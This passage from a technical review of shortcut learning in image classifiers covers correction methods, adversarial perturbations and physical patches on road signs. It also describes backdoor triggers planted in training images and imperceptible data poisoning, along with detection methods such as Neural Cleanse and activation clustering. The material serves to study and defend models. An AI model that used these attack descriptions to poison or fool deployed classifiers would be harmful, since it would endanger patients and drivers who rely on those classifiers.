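The name refers to passing the teacher's knowledge to the classifier. Suppose the generator changes a cancerous slide from purple to pink, and the classifier's answer changes to "healthy". A pathologist sees the same cancer cells and labels the new image "cancerous", so it joins the group of cancerous, pink slides, which made up only 8 of the laboratory's 800 training slides. Adding 384 such images would bring that group level with the 392 cancerous, purple slides. Counting each of the 8 original slides 49 times would also balance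 the two groups, but the edited images show cells from many more samples.

The teacher judges one image at a time and does not have to name the cue or draw a mask, which makes the method especially useful for stains and other cues that cover the whole image. But it depends heavily on the generator. If the generator blurs the cells when it changes the colour, the pathologist may not be able to label the result. Generated images may also contain faint processing traces, as the tests of pretrained encoders suggest. If nearly all the pink cancerous slides are generated and all the pink healthy ones are real, the classifier can learn those traces as a new shortcut. Adding generated versions of healthy pink slides would weaken the link between the traces and cancer.

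### From a black circle to a corrected skin classifier

Reveal2Revise combines several of these techniques in a cycle of finding a suspicious cue, representing it, correcting the model, and testing the model again. Pahde and colleagues applied it to ISIC 2019, a collection of 25,331 skin photographs in eight classes. The collection already contains coloured plasters beside benign lesions, and rulers and ink marks beside malignant ones. The researchers also added a black circle, like the edge of a microscope's view, to 20% of the melanoma images and to no other class, so that they would have a cue whose exact position they knew.

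The researchers first ran SpRAy on a ResNet-50's melanoma images. When they clustered ordinary heatmaps, they found the circle but not the rulers, whose position varies from image to image. They then clustered the images by the maximum relevance each channel in a later layer received at any position, which also grouped the ruler images together.

The researchers also clustered the channels by how the network used them across images. This revealed unusual groups of channels that responded to rulers and to a bluish tint. A rare but valid sign of disease can look just as unusual, so a person still has to judge each group. Searching for outliers can also miss a cue that the model uses all the time. When the researchers added noise to half of the heart recordings for one condition, the noisy recordings formed the main pattern instead of an unusual one.

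The second step is to compute a direction for the cue from the first few images found. Ranking the whole collection by *v* · *a* brings further candidates to the top, and a person checks them, corrects the labels and recomputes the direction. Pahde and colleagues measured the ranking by average precision, which is 1 if every image with the cue ranks above every image without it. In the third stage of the ResNet-50, the direction scored 0.92 for rulers and 0.86 for the circle, while the best single unit scored 0.70 and 0.26. The ranking also uncovered unlabelled rulers.

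Applying Layer-wise Relevance Propagation to the score *v* · *a* produces a heatmap showing where the cue is, and a threshold turns the heatmap into a mask. For the circle, the masks overlapped poorly with the true region, scoring at most 0.16 on Network Dissection's overlap measure. The network responded to the circle's edge, while the true mask covered the entire dark area. Yet with VGG16, an older convolutional network, Right for the Right Reasons worked about as well with the automatic masks as with the true ones. This makes sense if marking the edge covers the evidence that the network used.

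For the final step, the researchers added the circle to test images from every class. An uncorrected model should then mistake many other lesions for melanoma. These are the results for VGG16, with true masks for Right for the Right Reasons:

| Correction | Accuracy, clean images | Accuracy, circle added | Relevance on the circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 25% | 45% |
| Right for the Right Reasons | 82% | 73% | 5% |
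| Right-reason ClArC | 82% | 64% | 28% |
| Projection | 42% | 58% | 21% |
| Reactive projection | 84% | 59% | 21% |

Plain projection halved accuracy on clean images, and the reactive version avoided nearly all of that loss. Pahde and colleagues attribute the loss to collateral damage. This is probably right, but it does not explain why accuracy ended up lower on clean images than on those with the circle, since the edit removes the same direction from both.

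Right for the Right Reasons clearly changed the model's behaviour here, unlike the heatmap terms in the clothing experiment. One possible reason is that the mask marked the circle itself instead of everything outside the lesion. Another is that the penalty limited the network's absolute sensitivity to the circle. One of the terms in the clothing experiment limited only the share of the heatmap that fell outside the object, which a network can reduce by becoming more sensitive to the object without becoming less sensitive to the cue.

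In the other networks, the heatmap was a poor indicator of how well the correction worked. With ResNet-50, right-reason ClArC raised accuracy on images with the circle from 28% to 76%, but the share of relevance on the circle fell only from 55% to 42%. With a vision transformer, the same method reduced the measured sensitivity to the circle's direction from 1.47 to 0.00, but accuracy rose only from 27% to 31%. Information about the circle presumably still affected the answer through directions that the penalty did not cover.

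These corrections all targeted cues that the researchers had inserted. The search also found real cues, the rulers and plasters, but that is not evidence that the corrections work on real cues.

### Letting other models draw the masks

Outlining irrelevant areas in thousands of images takes too much time for most specialists. Koebler, Kuhn and colleagues, in *LVLM-Aided Alignment of Task-Specific Vision Models*, ask an expert for a written description of each class and have a vision-language model apply it to individual images. The method works as follows:

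1. Select the training images on which the classifier's probabilities have the lowest entropy. The assumption is that shortcuts are easy to learn, so the classifier is most confident where it uses one.
2. Compute a heatmap for each selected image and discard the negative values.
3. Divide the image into regions by fitting several overlapping bell-shaped distributions to the remaining heat.
4. Show the image and its regions to GPT-4o, along with the correct label and the expert's description, and ask which regions are relevant. A second request turns its answer into a yes or no for each region.
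5. Mark the rejected regions in a mask and fine-tune the classifier with Right for the Right Reasons.

The third step divides the picture into regions by what the classifier uses rather than by where the objects are. Each region's weight is its share of the positive evidence. If 60% of that evidence lies on a hospital tag and 40% on a knee joint, the tag gets its own region with a weight of about 0.6, and GPT-4o only has to recognise that a tag gives no information about the knee.

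One test used handwritten digits with a grey patch in a random corner. The patch's shade indicated the digit in training but was random in testing. Koebler and colleagues selected 256 training images and divided each into three regions. In the example they show, GPT-4o correctly rejected the region with the patch, and after fine-tuning the heatmap lay almost entirely on the digit. They report that the method substantially reduced reliance on spurious features in both artificial and medical images. The heatmap alone would be weak evidence of this, because the penalty acts directly on gradients.

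The expert decides what the class looks like, and GPT-4o checks whether each region fits that description. If GPT-4o wrongly rejects a faint sign of disease, the classifier learns to ignore that sign during fine-tuning, so an expert should check a sample of the masks. The expert can also correct the second request by adding example descriptions with the right verdicts. The method accepts or rejects whole regions, so it cannot reject a stain colour without also rejecting the tissue.

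Concept-guided fine-tuning, a 2026 method for vision transformers, relies even more on other models to define good evidence. A language model proposes parts that identify a class, such as a bird's beak and wings, and a vision-language model finds them in the images. Fine-tuning then moves the transformer's relevance towards those parts and away from the background. These parts are a more precise target than the outline of the whole object, but the target depends on the language model's proposals, which may leave out a part that matters.

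### When the labels cannot separate the cues

If the background matches the bird in every training image, the labels cannot show whether the model should use the bird or the background. Reliance shaping supplies this information through the activations. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested it on a custom version of Waterbirds with 2,066 training images, all with matching backgrounds.

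They first took 64 birds and placed each on both water and land. The average difference between the activations of the two versions gave a direction for the background, without anyone having to label the birds. They then fine-tuned DINOv2 with a penalty on the square of a reliance score *r*. There are several ways to define the score. Suppose the waterbird logit is *a*₁ + 2*a*₂, the activation is (3, 5), and the background's direction is (0, 1):

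| Reliance score | Calculation | *r* |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | How fast the logit changes along the direction | 2 |
| Gradient times input | 2 × 5 | 10 |
| Swap | Logit with another image's background value of 1, minus the original logit: 5 − 13 | −8 |

The gradient version is essentially the penalty in right-reason ClArC. Applying the penalty to DINOv2's last layer gave a worst-group accuracy of 93% to 97.7%, depending on the score, compared with 51.6% for standard training. Applying it to a middle layer gave 85.9% to 93.8%.

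When the encoder stayed fixed, the choice of direction mattered more than the choice of score. Using the difference between averages as the direction gave a worst-group accuracy of about 90%, while using the direction of a trained classifier gave about 80%. This supports the earlier argument that the best direction for detecting a cue is not always the best for changing its influence.

Fel and colleagues also studied how a network can satisfy the penalty without doing what its designers want. If the direction stays fixed during training, the encoder can start to represent the background along a different direction, which the penalty doesn't affect. This may have happened with the black circle in the vision transformer. Recomputing the direction every 50 training steps raised worst-group accuracy from about 85% to 95%.

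The encoder can also stop representing the background altogether. In the example, gradient times input becomes zero if either the weight of 2 or the activation of 5 becomes zero. The gradient alone becomes zero only if the weight does. Losing the information is not always desirable, because an auditor may later want to check whether the model has started using the background again. The original direction still detected the background almost perfectly after training with a penalty on the gradient, but did little better than chance with the most accurate penalties on the last layer.

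Methods meant to erase a concept can merely hide it. LEACE removes the information about a concept that a linear probe could detect. When Fel and colleagues applied it to a middle layer, even a retrained linear probe reached an AUC of only 0.59 for the background, but a nonlinear probe stayed above 0.98. Two layers later, linear probes could detect the background again. The network had stored it in how units vary together, like the watermark that was present whenever two units had the same sign. An auditor who tests a correction only with linear probes at the edited layer could wrongly conclude that the cue is gone.

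In the Waterbirds experiment, whoever makes the pairs judges that changing the background should not change the answer. The pairs also break the correlation in the training data. An owner who can make them could label the 64 birds and add all 128 images to the training set, which would be a useful comparison.

The same approach can teach a model more specific rules. Fel and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise English springer spaniels by the tongue when it is visible and by the ears when it isn't. They used features from a sparse autoencoder to detect the tongue and to define both directions, so nobody had to outline either part. The heatmaps matched the rule, and hiding parts of the image confirmed that the classifier followed it.

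In their medical experiment, the task was to recognise a collapsed lung, and the spurious cue was the chest tube, or drain, that treats it. All 576 training X-rays with a collapsed lung showed a drain, and none of the other 576 did. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the outputs of an X-ray encoder and kept the 120 features that best separated the two classes. A language model, Claude Opus 5.5, then described what each feature responded to and rated from 0 to 10 how likely it was to be a spurious cue. It rated 38 features at least 8, including some for drains, electrode leads, text markers and image borders.

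A further set of X-rays was sorted by the activations of these features into those likely and unlikely to contain the cues, which gave the directions to penalise. Penalising up to eight directions worked better than penalising one, perhaps because drains vary in position and angle, or because the features covered several different cues. Worst-group accuracy was 33.3% with standard training and 56.0% when the same classifier was trained on balanced data. Several versions of reliance shaping matched or exceeded 56.0%.

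That comparison is weak because each group in the test set had only 25 patients, so an accuracy of 56% is uncertain by about 19 points in either direction. Even the balanced result would be far too low for medical use.

The procedure also depends on drain labels. Claude did not see any, but the 600 X-rays that supplied the directions had equal numbers with and without a drain in each class, and balancing them this way required labels. The researchers also chose the penalty's strength and the number of directions by worst-group accuracy on validation images, which requires drain labels too. An owner without these labels could use Claude's ratings to find suspicious features, but could not yet follow the rest of the procedure.

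## Images and training data altered to mislead the model

Someone who wants a model to give wrong answers can alter the images it receives or the images it is trained on. The copyright tags on horse pictures, by contrast, were not added to fool a classifier.

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an image, usually too small for a person to notice, computed to make a model answer wrongly. Researchers limit its size with a norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single colour value, and the ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A common ℓ∞ limit is 8/255, which lets each colour value change by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. A physical patch is a printed pattern stuck on an object or placed in the camera's view. It changes only a small area of the image, but by as much as the attacker likes.

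An attacker can plant a trigger, also called a backdoor, by adding a mark such as a small yellow square to some training images and giving them all the same label. The model learns to associate the square with that label but behaves normally when the square is absent, so an ordinary test does not reveal the problem. The watermark on ImageNet's images of cartons has a similar effect, although nobody intended it.

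### Patterns that look like noise

Small perturbations might work because networks have random flaws. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue instead that many perturbations exploit patterns that really do predict the label. They define a feature as any function *f* that turns an image *x* into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With labels *y* of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if

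average of *y* · *f*(*x*) ≥ *ρ*, for some *ρ* > 0

and robustly useful if it still predicts the label after the worst allowed perturbation *δ*:

average of min_δ *y* · *f*(*x* + *δ*) ≥ *γ*, for some *γ* > 0

Suppose 1,000 colour values, on a scale from 0 to 1, are each 0.02 higher than usual in pictures of cats and 0.02 lower in pictures of dogs. If each value also varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.2, one value identifies the animal 54% of the time, but the sum of all 1,000 does so 99.9% of the time. An attacker who lowers each value by 0.03 in a cat picture moves the sum, on average, from 20 above its usual level to 10 below, so it gives the wrong answer about 94% of the time. The sum is useful but not robust, and training a network only for accuracy does not discourage it from relying on such features.

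To test whether real images contain such patterns, Ilyas and colleagues perturbed each CIFAR-10 training image until a standard network assigned it to a chosen target class. They relabelled each image as its target class and trained a new network on the results. The labels would look wrong to a person, because a dog labelled "cat" still looks like a dog. Yet the new network correctly classified 63.3% of ordinary test images when the targets were random, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. When every class had a fixed target, so that all dogs became "cats", accuracy was 43.7%. The second result is more convincing because learning from the visible objects would have led the network to the wrong class.

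### Objections to the argument

Some visible evidence may leak into the perturbations. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) attributes at least 23.5 percentage points of the random-target version's 88% accuracy to robust features. This weakens the evidence from that version, but leakage does not easily explain the result with fixed targets, where robust features should lower accuracy.

*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) shows that other perturbations exploit the flaws of a single network. Nakkiran searched for perturbations that fooled one network while ten others still gave the correct answer. These fooled the first network 98.6% of the time but newly trained networks only 0.8% of the time. Perturbations made in the usual way fooled newly trained networks 52.1% of the time. A network trained on images perturbed by Nakkiran's method, with fixed targets, recognised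 only 2.5% of ordinary images correctly, so the perturbations contained almost nothing useful about the target class. Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed all perturbations exploit useful features. As long as some do, repairing the flaws will not remove the vulnerability.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) raise the objection most relevant to shortcuts in their paper *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*. They made one set of images with mainly robust features and another with mainly non-robust ones, then trained encoders on each set with four methods, three of which use no labels. They divided each encoder's accuracy by the same method's accuracy on ordinary images. On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio across the four methods was 0.79 for robust features and 0.31 for non-robust ones. They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to supervised training.

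This strengthens the comparison with shortcuts in one way, since both help a classifier but carry little information about the object. A shortcut in the sense used for audits, though, depends on a correlation that fails outside the collected data. The faint patterns fail when an attacker changes them, but nobody in this debate showed that they also fail at a new hospital or with a new camera.

People may be able to see some of these patterns. According to *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), people who had to choose the label a computer would give did much better than chance on most of the adversarial images tested. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes a different cause for adversarial examples, the sharing of units between concepts. The experiment with fixed targets is still good evidence that some perturbations contain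 useful information, but not that all of them do.

### Adversarial training

The most widely studied defence trains the network on perturbed images:

minimise over *θ*: average over (*x*, *y*) of max_{‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε*} *L*(*θ*; *x* + *δ*, *y*)

Here *θ* is the network's weights, *L* is the loss and *ε* is the limit on the perturbation. For each batch of images, the inner step searches for the perturbation that raises the loss most, usually by projected gradient descent. This method moves the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the loss, cuts back any change beyond the limit, and repeats. The outer step then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images. With ten repetitions in the inner step, each weight update takes about eleven times as much computation as in standard training.

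The cat and dog example shows why making a network robust to altered images lowers its clean accuracy, which is its accuracy on unaltered images. A network that must withstand changes of 0.03 cannot rely on the sum of the 1,000 values. If the remaining visible evidence is right 95% of the time, clean accuracy falls from 99.9% to 95%.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, measures robust accuracy, the share of images that a model still gets right under a standard set of four attacks. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared its adversarially trained models with ordinary models. These are the averages under ℓ∞ attacks, where the last column compares clean accuracy with that of an ordinary network of the same or a similar design:

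| Dataset | Limit | Models | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points |

The most robust CIFAR-10 model in the comparison classified 93.6% of clean images correctly, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary model. Its robust accuracy, the share of images it still classified correctly when an attacker made changes that people would barely notice, was 75.28%. Bunzel published the comparison in July 2026, but its newest CIFAR-10 entries date from 2024, so it may miss later progress.

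The losses in the table are approximate because Bunzel often found no ordinary result for the exact design and had to use a related one. With exact matches only, the loss on CIFAR-100 falls to 14.0 points. Combining a robust classifier with an ordinary one can reduce the loss. One such hybrid came within 4.3 points of the best ordinary CIFAR-10 model, the smallest difference among the 98.

Robust accuracy also depends on which attacks the test uses. A stronger attack may find perturbations that these four missed, and later attacks have broken many defences that had seemed to work.

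### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee that holds for every possible attack within a certain distance. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, add random Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, classify each copy, and return the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation *σ*, no perturbation with an ℓ2 norm below *R* can change that answer:

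*R* = (*σ*/2) · (Φ⁻¹(*p*_A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*_B))

Here *p*_A is a lower bound on the probability of the most common class, *p*_B is an upper bound on the probability of any other class, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. Suppose *σ* is 0.5 and *p*_A is 0.9. The other classes share at most 0.1, so *p*_B is 0.1, and Φ⁻¹ gives 1.28 and −1.28. The certified radius is 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64.

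The proof uses the worst-case classifier that fits these probabilities, which has a straight boundary perpendicular to the perturbation. Noisy copies of the original image fall on the correct side 90% of the time, so the image is 1.28 standard deviations from the boundary, a distance of 0.64. A perturbation must be at least that large to lower the probability to 50%. The guarantee holds for any network design.

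Nobody can compute *p*_A exactly for a large network, so the method estimates a lower bound from samples. If 100 noisy copies all get the same label, the bound at 99.9% confidence is 0.93, which gives a radius of 0.75. If 10,000 copies all agree, the radius is 1.6. A larger guaranteed radius requires more runs of the model for each image.

More noise can extend the guarantee, but it also hides the object. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers within a radius of 0.5 for 49% of images, using a model with 67% clean accuracy. For a radius of 3, the share of images certified fell to 12% and clean accuracy to 44%.

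These radii are small. A standard ImageNet input has 150,528 colour values, and changing each by 8/255 gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of about 12. As *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) explains, this kind of noise certifies only an ℓ2 ball, and researchers have developed other kinds of noise for other shapes. The certificate guarantees only that the answer will stay the same, so a cancer diagnosis based on stain colour can be certified.

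### Patches on road signs

A patch far exceeds these limits. Changing each colour value by 0.5 across 50 by 50 pixels gives an ℓ2 norm of 43. A patch also has to work from different distances and angles, so laboratory results are a poor guide to the danger on the road.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested published attacks on commercial driving systems. Some attacks worked every time against particular functions of particular systems, but overall success was much lower than earlier work on academic models had suggested. One likely reason is that many commercial systems remember a sign after detecting it, so a patch meant to hide the sign has to work in every frame. If a patch works in 90% of frames and the frames are independent, it will work in 30 frames in a row only about 4% of the time. Real frames are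 not independent, so the true figure would be higher, but testing single images still overstates the danger of such patches. Memory may make attacks that create a false sign more effective, because one false detection can persist.

### Finding planted triggers

A defender who has the model and some clean images can try to reconstruct a trigger. Neural Cleanse, a method from 2019, searches for the smallest mark that moves images of every other class into class *c*:

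minimise over *m*, *p*: Σ_x *L*(*θ*; (1 − *m*) · *x* + *m* · *p*, *c*) + *λ* Σ_i |*m*_i|

The mask *m* sets where the mark goes, *p* is its pattern, and *λ* sets the penalty for large masks. The defender repeats the search for each class and looks for an unusually small mask. If nine classes need masks of 60 to 90 pixels and the tenth needs only 9, the tenth probably has a trigger. The defender can paste the reconstructed mark onto new images to check whether it works, then retrain the model on marked images with their correct labels.

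A small mask does not show that anyone planted the mark, since a natural shortcut such as a copyright tag could also produce one. The search would also work poorly on a colour cast, because the mask would have to cover the whole image.

Activation clustering, from 2018, needs the training images but does not have to reconstruct the mark. For each class, the defender records the activations in the network's last hidden layer, compresses them to a few dimensions and splits the images into two clusters. Suppose 4,500 images labelled "speed limit" show speed limit signs and 500 show stop signs with a yellow square. The network gives both groups the same label but uses different features to do so, so the 500 often form a separate cluster. A person can inspect the smaller cluster, or the defender can retrain without it and check how the new model classifies the removed images.

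A normal class may also split in two, for example into photographs taken by day and by night, so an uneven split is a reason to inspect the images but doesn't prove that they were altered. Clustering may miss a trigger that appears in very few images, or one designed to produce ordinary activations.

Inspecting labels would not catch every attack either. Nakkiran points out that the experiment with fixed targets also works in reverse. An attacker could perturb the CIFAR-10 training images imperceptibly while leaving every label correct, and the resulting model would give the attacker's chosen wrong label on 43.7% of ordinary test images. This attack leaves no visible mark to reconstruct, but the drop in ordinary accuracy would reveal it.

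### Why a robust model can still use the background

Adversarial training limits a model's response to small changes, but replacing a lake with a forest, or a purple stain with a pink one, is a large change. A model could withstand every perturbation within 8/255 and still classify birds entirely by their backgrounds. Adversarial training might even encourage reliance on backgrounds, because a large expanse of water is harder to disguise with small changes than fine detail on a bird.

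*Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) analyses the problem in a linear model. Suppose the bird and the background each have a value of 1. A model with weights of 1 and 0 uses only the bird, and one with weights of 0.5 and 0.5 uses both. Each produces a score of 1. An ℓ2 perturbation of size *ε* can lower the first score by *ε* but the second by only 0.71*ε*, so adversarial training favours using the background as well. An ℓ∞ perturbation can lower both scores by *ε*, so using the background has no advantage unless its value is larger. If that value is 3, for example, weights of 0.5 and 0.17 also give a score of 1, and the ℓ∞ perturbation can lower it by only 0.67*ε*.

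Moayeri and colleagues then tested 20 adversarially trained ResNets, ten trained against ℓ2 attacks and ten against ℓ∞ attacks. On ImageNet-9, nine of the ten ℓ2 models lost more accuracy than standard models when the backgrounds came from random classes, but only five of the ten ℓ∞ models did. For Waterbirds, the researchers first trained a new last layer. Breaking the link between bird and background then hurt all ten ℓ2 models and six of the ten ℓ∞ models more than it hurt standard ones. Across these two datasets, the evidence that ℓ2 training increases reliance on backgrounds is fairly strong for these networks, while the results for ℓ∞ training are close to an even split.

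A shortcut can also raise a model's robust accuracy, which is its accuracy under attack. Moayeri and colleagues tinted CIFAR-10 images slightly red or green, depending on their class. When the test images kept this correlation between tint and class, networks trained with a stronger correlation had higher robust accuracy. A high score on a robustness benchmark is therefore no evidence that a model avoids shortcuts.

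Some evidence suggests a link in the other direction, from shortcuts to perturbations. Sadiku, Chitranshi and colleagues (2025), in *Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations*, repeated the relabelling experiment on Waterbirds. Networks trained on perturbed images with random target labels reached about 86% accuracy on ordinary test images, but only 56.6% to 61.7% in the worst group, compared with 65.0% after standard training. Since the random labels were unrelated to the original backgrounds, the networks presumably learned the background shortcut from the perturbations. Requiring the altered images to look typical of the target class raised worst-group accuracy to 76.1%, still well below the 91.4% that Group DRO reached on the same benchmark.

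Adversarial training may be more useful against faint shortcuts, such as the compression and camera traces that pretrained encoders pick up. These traces change pixel values only slightly, so a model that resists small changes should be less able to use them. None of these experiments tested this, so a model's owner would have to measure its sensitivity to the traces before and after training.

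## Judging whether a correction worked

The owner of a corrected model needs to test it on images where the cue and the object disagree, but usually has few of them. In April 2026, Delzer and Bender published a comparison of how five corrections perform when such images are scarce.

### Five corrections and eight counterexamples

Delzer and Bender trained ResNet-18 networks from random starting weights on tasks with two classes and one known cue:

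- Squares: whether a small square is dark or bright, with the brightness of the background as the cue
- Smiling: whether the person in a celebrity portrait is smiling, with the opacity of a watermark as the cue
- Blond: whether the person is blond, with gender as the cue
- Camelyon17: whether a tissue slide shows cancer, with the stain colours of two hospitals as the cue
- Follicles: whether an ovarian follicle has started to grow, with its size as the cue

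All except Follicles came in two versions, which makes nine datasets. In the symmetric version, the cue matches the class in 98% of images, as it does for the laboratory's slides. In the asymmetric version, one class is split evenly between the two states of the cue, and 98% of the other class shares one state. Each version has 800 training and 200 validation images, so a minority group has 8 images for training and 2 for validation. Follicles has a natural correlation and at least 93 training images in every group. The test sets for the other datasets are much larger.

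Each correction started from the same trained network and used correct group labels if it needed them. The table shows some of the results in per cent, with average group accuracy before the slash and worst-group accuracy after it. The last row is calculated from all nine datasets.

| Dataset | Uncorrected | Deep feature reweighting | Group DRO | Projective ClArC | Right-reason ClArC | Counterfactual distillation |
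|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 / 1.8 | 52.1 / 4.8 | 61.3 / 50.3 | 78.6 / 37.3 | 79.6 / 53.6 | 94.5 / 88.3 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 / 1.0 | 58.2 / 1.5 | 64.0 / 42.7 | 65.6 / 14.3 | 80.5 / 65.4 | 86.6 / 84.4 |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 / 38.2 | 73.1 / 35.8 | 73.0 / 39.4 | 74.4 / 38.8 | 74.5 / 55.8 | 79.1 / 52.1 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 / 9.2 | 63.2 / 23.0 | 72.6 / 53.9 | 72.1 / 62.6 | 81.3 / 68.7 | 78.7 / 45.9 |
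| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 / 42.1 | 81.8 / 60.5 | 81.0 / 75.6 | 81.5 / 65.3 | 75.1 / 54.9 | 75.4 / 36.2 |
| Follicles | 72.5 / 48.1 | 82.7 / 70.8 | 79.2 / 66.7 | 76.6 / 66.7 | 79.8 / 66.7 | 83.9 / 66.7 |
| Mean of all nine | 64.7 / 22.3 | 68.8 / 35.8 | 71.3 / 48.4 | 75.2 / 47.9 | 78.9 / 60.5 | 84.1 / 63.4 |

Counterfactual knowledge distillation had the highest average group accuracy on six of the nine datasets and the second highest on two. Sidney Bender, one of the study's two authors, worked with colleagues to create both that method and the program that generates its counterfactual images. The study comes with its code, so other researchers can check the result, which would be more convincing if they confirmed it.

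The method's lead also depends on the measure. By worst-group accuracy, it came first on four datasets and right-reason ClArC came first on three, and their means differ by only 2.9 points.

Counterfactual distillation had its worst results on the tissue slides, although it should in principle suit a stain colour. On the symmetric slides, four of the five corrections raised worst-group accuracy above 45%, and counterfactual distillation gave the smallest gain of those four. On the asymmetric slides, it left average group accuracy unchanged and lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%. Delzer and Bender could not find the cause. The generated slides looked plausible to them, but judging such images properly takes a pathologist.

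### How even the contest was

Counterfactual distillation needs a teacher but no group labels. Delzer and Bender used a second network, trained on a balanced version of the data, to stand in for an expert who classifies minority images correctly. This teacher judged four generated images for every training and validation image, or 4,000 for a dataset of 1,000. A pathologist with time to judge 4,000 images could instead label the stain colour of all 1,000 original slides, which would provide the group labels that the other methods need.

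Deep feature reweighting was at a clear disadvantage because it retrained the last layer on 32 images, 8 from each group, which in most cases the network had already memorised. The loss was close to zero before the correction began. Kirichenko and colleagues recommend using images that were not used to train the network, but Delzer and Bender gave every method the same data and acknowledge that this probably weakened deep feature reweighting. On Follicles, where the method had 372 images and the network had not fitted them all, it came within 1.2 points of the best average. Group DRO was at a similar disadvantage because it started from a trained network instead of training one from scratch.

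The comparison is therefore most relevant when a finished model relies on a strong shortcut and its owner has no prospect of getting new images. It is much less relevant when the owner can collect a few hundred counterexamples.

Some of the gains are also smaller than they look. On symmetric Squares, Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 1.8% to 50.3%, but random guessing would score 50% in every group. The average accuracy of 61.3% suggests the corrected network was only moderately better than guessing. On Blond, the minority group has 165 test images, so the difference between 55.8% and 52.1% is six images. On Follicles, four corrections tied at 66.7% and the fifth reached 70.8%. Those figures fit a worst group of 24 images, in which case the fifth correction got one more image right than the others.

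### When clustering supplies the group labels

An owner rarely has group labels, and every correction in the comparison except counterfactual distillation needs them. Delzer and Bender therefore repeated the experiments with labels from Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which clusters heatmaps. The following counts for minority groups are calculated from the percentages they report:

| Minority group | Images in the group | Images SpRAy put there | Correct |
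|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric: dark square, dark background | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Squares, symmetric: bright square, bright background | 10 | 11 | 9 |
| Smiling, symmetric: not smiling, bold watermark | 10 | 30 | 6 |
| Smiling, symmetric: smiling, faint watermark | 10 | 12 | 7 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric: cancer, rare stain | 10 | 11 | 9 |

SpRAy did well when the cue was simple and obvious. But for people who were not smiling and had a bold watermark, only 20% of the images it selected belonged in the group. A method that gives this group extra weight would mostly upweight the wrong images.

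SpRAy produced no usable labels for either version of Blond or for asymmetric Smiling, and on symmetric Camelyon17 it produced them for only one class. According to the study's text, symmetric Smiling was left out, but the tables include results for that version and not the asymmetric one, so this is probably an error in the text.

To get even these results, Delzer and Bender had to plot the heatmaps' positions and outline clusters by hand, because automatic clustering almost never gave usable labels. They also tried many settings and knew what the cue was. They doubt that someone without that knowledge could get the same labels.

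Some of the failures may have been discoveries of other shortcuts. On the slides, SpRAy grouped images by a black bar that happened to appear only on healthy tissue, and on Blond it often grouped them by background colour. The network may have used either feature as a shortcut, but the study could not measure this because nobody had labelled them.

Poor labels could make a correction harmful. On asymmetric Camelyon17, Group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 75.6% with correct labels and 38.6% with SpRAy's, below the uncorrected network's 42.1%. On Follicles, right-reason ClArC's average fell from 79.8% to 68.8%, also below the uncorrected network.

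Other results improved with worse labels, which is hard to explain except by chance. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy on symmetric Smiling rose from 4.8% to 40.8%. On symmetric Squares, right-reason ClArC's rose from 53.6% to 75.2%, although only about 3 in 1,000 SpRAy labels were wrong. If so few wrong labels can accompany a 22-point change, a gap of that size between two methods in a single run is weak evidence that one is better.

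### Choosing a model on two images per group

Much of this instability comes from how the owner chooses among corrected models. Each correction has settings, such as which layer to edit and how long to train, and the owner usually keeps the version with the highest average group accuracy on the validation images. If a group has only two validation images, getting one of them right or wrong changes the average over four groups by 12.5 percentage points.

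The search for projective ClArC covered 13 positions in the network, two classes from which to compute the cue's direction, and two ways to compute it, giving at least 52 combinations. Suppose all 52 corrected models are right only half the time in the minority groups. The symmetric version has four minority validation images, so each model has a 1 in 16 chance of getting them all right. If the results were independent, there would be a 97% chance that at least one of the 52 models got all four right. The actual chance is lower because the models start from the same network. But a good model that is right 90% of the time would get all four right only 66% of the time, so the top score is still likely to go to a lucky model.

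Delzer and Bender found that model selection missed a better correction in some cases. On asymmetric Blond, projective ClArC worked best on test images when they edited the sixth layer, but editing the first layer scored best on validation images. On Follicles, they used validation images to choose a direction that gave a test average of 76.6%, while the covariance-based direction with the same settings would have given 81.1%. On symmetric Smiling with SpRAy's labels, the model selected for right-reason ClArC averaged 57.0%, although another of the 20 best-ranked models would have done about as well as the best one found with correct labels.

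Tuning more settings raises the risk of selecting a poor model that scored well by chance. That may be why Group DRO, which had only one tuned setting, gave steadier results than right-reason ClArC. Selecting models by loss instead of accuracy made no substantial difference.

Counterfactual distillation uses a different score, called feedback accuracy. It is the share of generated images on which the teacher agrees that the class has changed:

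Feedback accuracy = images where the teacher agrees / all generated images

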